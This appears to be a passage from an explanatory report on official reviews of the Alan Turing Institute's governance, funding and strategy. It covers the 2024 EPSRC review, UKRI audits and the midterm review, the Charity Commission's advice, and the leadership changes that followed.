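Staff said the institute was badly governed, while ministers and critics such as Chalmers said it was underperforming. Official bodies examined both charges. EPSRC and UKRI reviewed the institute's research, strategy and governance in 2023 and again in 2026. Between those reviews, the Charity Commission looked at whether the trustees were meeting their legal duties.

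### The five-year review

The most detailed public examination is EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024). An outside panel worked on it from May to December 2023, before any of the staff letters, and it was published the following spring. Nick Jennings, vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, chaired the panel. The other six outside members included the transport department's chief scientific adviser and two people from the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. None of the seven represented the institute's 13 universities, which was important because the panel had to judge how much power the founders should have. But the defence laboratory was one of the institute's partners, and Kedar Pandya, the EPSRC official who advised the panel, was also responsible for acting on its advice.

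The panel read the institute's documents and interviewed about 60 people, more than half of whom worked at the institute or sat on its board or advisory groups. The rest included government officials, foreign academics and staff from companies such as Roche. The institute picked the five achievements it presented as its "Jewels in the Crown", so the panel's evidence probably leaned in its favour.

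The panel was impressed by much of the research. It praised Project Bluebird, which built an AI system that could control a section of airspace in live trials, and IceNet, which forecasts Arctic sea ice six months ahead with a tiny fraction of the computing that older methods need. However, the panel did not think all the institute's programmes added to what universities were already doing. Some academics complained that the institute duplicated their work and competed with them for grants, though others told the panel the opposite.

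The 2024 review panel also could not easily tell how the institute had used its core funding, and therefore what the money had achieved. It concluded that individual programmes were good, but that the institute struggled to explain how they combined into an effective national institute.

### Why governance had become a barrier

The panel mainly criticised the agreement under which the founders had set up the institute. It gave every board member a veto and involved the board in operational decisions, so change was slow and difficult. The five founding universities kept this power even though they no longer provided core funding. Academics elsewhere felt shut out of what was supposed to be a national institute.

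Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) described the institute's governance more bluntly than the panel, which asked for a "fit-for-purpose" structure. UKRI's auditors, who examined governance separately, were milder still. They described a good system with some room for improvement and rated it "moderate" assurance. These judgements are compatible because the auditors mostly checked risk management and internal controls, while the panel was more concerned with who held power.

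This was a different complaint from the one staff made later. The founders' agreement dated from 2015, long before Innes or Gurr arrived, and the panel said it had confidence in both of them. But this is weak evidence of how they performed, because Innes only took over while the review was under way.

The panel raised two concerns before the staff did. It noted that the diversity it saw among staff was less evident among senior leaders, and it recommended that the institute address this. It had finished its report by December 2023, before staff objected to the four male appointments in March 2024. The panel also doubted that staff understood Turing 2.0 as clearly as Innes and Gurr did.

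UKRI's other audit, of how the institute accounted for research grants, gave a less favourable rating of "limited" assurance. Staff didn't fill in timesheets consistently, so the institute couldn't prove that the salaries it charged to UKRI projects matched the hours people had worked. It also charged overheads at a flat rate, which EPSRC had accepted as a stopgap. UKRI decided to check the institute's final spending statements more closely until the institute had fixed these problems. The audit gives some support to the whistleblowers' later complaint that spending lacked transparency, but it found poor record-keeping rather than dishonesty.

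The panel set four conditions for further core funding:

- a new governance structure, by the end of 2024
- a clearer account of what Turing 2.0 would do and achieve
- a plan for carrying it out, including which existing activities would stop
- a financial plan for the next five years

The last three were due in March 2024. The third condition matters to the later dispute over projects because it shows that, more than a year before Kyle wrote his letter, the funder was asking what the institute would drop. But the panel did not choose the projects or tell the institute how to treat the people working on them.

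The panel also put some of the blame on EPSRC, which had been giving the institute core funding one year at a time. The panel called this "detrimental" because managers couldn't plan long programmes without taking large risks. It recommended at least £15m a year for five years, and told EPSRC to understand the consequences of the model it had used to set up the institute before using it again.

### The Charity Commission's advice

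By early September 2025, the Charity Commission had opened a compliance case after the whistleblowers' complaint, Civil Society reported. In March 2026, it closed the case without a statutory inquiry and gave the trustees formal regulatory advice and guidance.

The Charities Act 2011 gives the Charity Commission the power to issue such advice. A framework document from the Charity Commission (2023) places this power under the regulator's general job of helping charities to run themselves better, but other Commission guidance lists advice among the powers for dealing with wrongdoing. Trustees may receive it because their procedures need improving or because they have failed in their duties. The Commission's *Charity inquiry Dar ul Uloom Islamia Rizwia Bralawai* describes a 2019 case in which the regulator used formal advice to tell another charity's trustees that failing to take reasonable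 steps to protect people was a serious breach of duty.

The Guardian reported that the Charity Commission had "warned" the institute about its legal duties. The word is reasonable in everyday English, but the regulator gave the trustees advice. An official warning is a separate power, which it reserves for cases where advice would not be enough.

A statutory inquiry would have been a bigger step. According to the Charity Commission's *Statutory inquiries into charities*, when the regulator examines possible misconduct or mismanagement, it can consider whether trustees exposed employees to harm or undue risk by not following good practice. The staff's complaints about culture therefore fell within its concerns. It may have decided against an inquiry because it thought the allegations were weak, but it could equally have thought that some were true and that the trustees could put things right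 themselves.

Something like the second happened a month earlier at World Vision UK. According to Civil Society's *Regulator ends intervention at international development charity* (2026), the Charity Commission closed a case about an allegedly "toxic" workplace there after the charity assured the regulator that it had taken steps to address the concerns. The Commission gave the trustees advice there too, and said it might take further action if they did not follow it. The decision depended on what the charity had done since the allegations, so it did not clear the charity of them.

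Outsiders often can't tell which explanation applies, because the Charity Commission publishes concluding statements on cases where it hasn't opened an inquiry only "exceptionally", according to its *Case concluding statements*.

The decision makes it harder to accept Gurr's claim to the BBC that the accusations had "no substance", because a regulator that saw nothing to improve would have had little reason to give the trustees formal advice. But the advice could have been about matters the whistleblowers didn't raise, and Gurr was describing the result of another investigation. The decision is not evidence about the quality of the institute's research.

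### UKRI's midterm review

A week after the Guardian's report on the regulator, UKRI published a summary of its midterm review. The summary calls the review independent and refers to a panel, but it doesn't name the members or describe their evidence. This makes the review's conclusions harder to assess than those of the 2024 review.

The reviewers praised the institute's people and partnerships and found "clear evidence of scientific excellence", but concluded that "overall strategic alignment and value for money are not yet satisfactory". UKTN reported that the institute itself had been deemed "unsatisfactory", although the reviewers' conclusion covered only those two aspects of its work.

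The panel made five recommendations. Most of them deal with problems that EPSRC's panel or UKRI's auditors had already raised in the five-year review.

| Subject | Five-year review, 2024 | Midterm review, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Three grand challenges, with a clear plan for each | A single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core |
| Governance | An independent board on which nobody has a veto | Stronger governance and more transparent priority-setting |
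| Outside advice | More work on getting external strategic advice | Bring back external scientific advice and scrutiny |
| Stakeholders | A more representative board and a partnership plan | Stronger engagement, including representation on the board |
| Money | A five-year financial plan, with monitoring | A value for money framework agreed with EPSRC |

The repetition is the best official support for the view that the institute was still badly governed. Its trustees had adopted a new constitution in February 2024 that dealt with the vetoes, yet two years later reviewers still wanted stronger governance, so the founders' old agreement can't fully explain the problem. But the summary doesn't specify what was still wrong or make any finding about the culture of fear that staff alleged.

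The institute's access to outside advice seems to have got worse between the two reviews. In 2023 it had advisory groups for science, skills and engagement, and the five-year panel interviewed a member of each. The 2026 panel wanted external scientific advice "reinstated", so the institute had presumably lost it since then. It would be odd for a research institute to give up such advice while deciding which projects to end.

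The midterm verdict on performance is less damning than it first appears, because the published evidence for it is thin. UKRI's summary gives no figures for value for money, and the panel was asking the institute and its funder, EPSRC, to agree on a framework for it. The reviewers therefore seem to have judged value for money before the two bodies had settled how to measure it. They may well have been right, since the earlier panel had also struggled to see what the core funding had bought.

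"Strategic alignment" also meant something different by 2026. The five-year panel had endorsed all three grand challenges and thought the strategy suitable for the next five years. By the midterm review, the government had asked for defence to come first, and the reviewers recommended a single mission built around it. An institute that had carried out the 2024 strategy perfectly would still have fallen short, so the two verdicts differ partly because the government wanted something different.

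The new mission may also conflict with the first panel's view that a national institute should bring together experts from the whole country. When the institute began to move towards defence, Harin Sellahewa, a computing professor at the University of Buckingham, warned in Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) that the change could "exclude many researchers and academics" and that people might stop seeing it as the national institute. UKRI's answer was apparently to put more stakeholders on the board, which would give outsiders a voice but not necessarily create work there for researchers in fields such as climate science.

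The institute's new plan, due in September 2026, was to come with a set of "critical success factors". UKRI would help the new chief executive develop both before independent assessors judged them.

### The progress finding of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Times Higher Education reported "positive progress", citing "a midterm review". Its subheading said an "academic review" had found the institute on the right trajectory. Neither term identifies the reviewers or shows how their finding relates to UKRI's verdict in April.

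This may have been the independent assessment UKRI had promised, since the plan was due two months earlier. If so, the assessors probably had a new plan and only about half a year of Williamson's leadership to judge. That was enough to show that the institute was changing course, but not that taxpayers were getting better research for their money.

UKRI also called its April exercise a midterm review, so the November report may instead describe a fuller version of the same work. One document could easily contain both "positive progress" and "not yet satisfactory". In that case, the November finding would be a more encouraging account of the institute before Williamson arrived, and the two reports should not be read as before and after. Either way, the finding is about progress, and the institute could have made progress on value for money without reaching a satisfactory level.

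### Who left, and the reasons they gave

Three senior people had left by September 2025: Jonathan Starck, the chief technology officer, and Helen Margetts and Cosmina Dorobantu, who jointly ran the public policy programme. The official reviews give no reason for any of these departures. All three people left during a bitter restructuring, but the timing alone doesn't show why they left or count as evidence against the leadership.

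When Innes announced her resignation in September 2025, she said that her work introducing a new strategy and reorganising the institute was coming to an end, and that "now is the right time for new leadership". She agreed to stay until the transformation programme finished later that year. Gurr thanked her for making sure the institute's priorities were "streamlined".

Civil Society reported in its headline that she had resigned "amid government pressure". Kyle had put pressure on the institute two months earlier by asking for executives who knew the defence sector. But in the remarks that Civil Society and Times Higher Education quoted, she didn't mention his letter or the whistleblowers, and neither outlet reported that anyone had forced her out. Mark Girolami, the chief scientist, became interim chief executive.

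Gurr resigned as chair at the start of April 2026, within days of UKRI publishing its review. The reason given was that he was becoming chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator. Research Live reported that the new post was for five years. Vanessa Lawrence, who had been co-deputy chair, became interim chair.

### George Williamson's plans

The institute named George Williamson its next chief executive in February 2026, two months before UKRI published the midterm review, and he started in May. He came from His Majesty's Government Communications Centre, a unit that, according to Stan, builds gadgets for the UK's spy agencies. Kyle had asked for this kind of security background.

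In his October 2026 interview with the Guardian, Williamson said the institute's main focus would be "national resilience", the first item in the mission UKRI's reviewers had recommended. His examples ranged from protecting critical systems to spotting disinformation backed by foreign states. He also said AI was now built into healthcare, defence and infrastructure. Some of the institute's health research might therefore survive under the new mission, if its researchers can present it as resilience work.

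In June 2026 the US government temporarily blocked foreign access to the most powerful models made by Anthropic, an American AI company. After the block, Williamson said that political and commercial pressures might sometimes keep the UK from using such systems, and that it should control some AI it could use without anyone's permission.

He suggested that the institute could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups to use, rather than compete with the largest AI companies. This is more realistic with core funding of about £20m a year, and no foreign government could withdraw a model that the UK had trained and stored itself. But smaller models wouldn't fully replace the ones the US blocked, and British users would probably still run them on foreign chips.

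The plan may also conflict with another of Kyle's requests. According to Civil Society, his letter said that reforms "should lead to reduced dependency" on government funding from 2026–27. But resilience is largely a public service, and start-ups tend to have little money, so the government may have to keep paying for most of this work.
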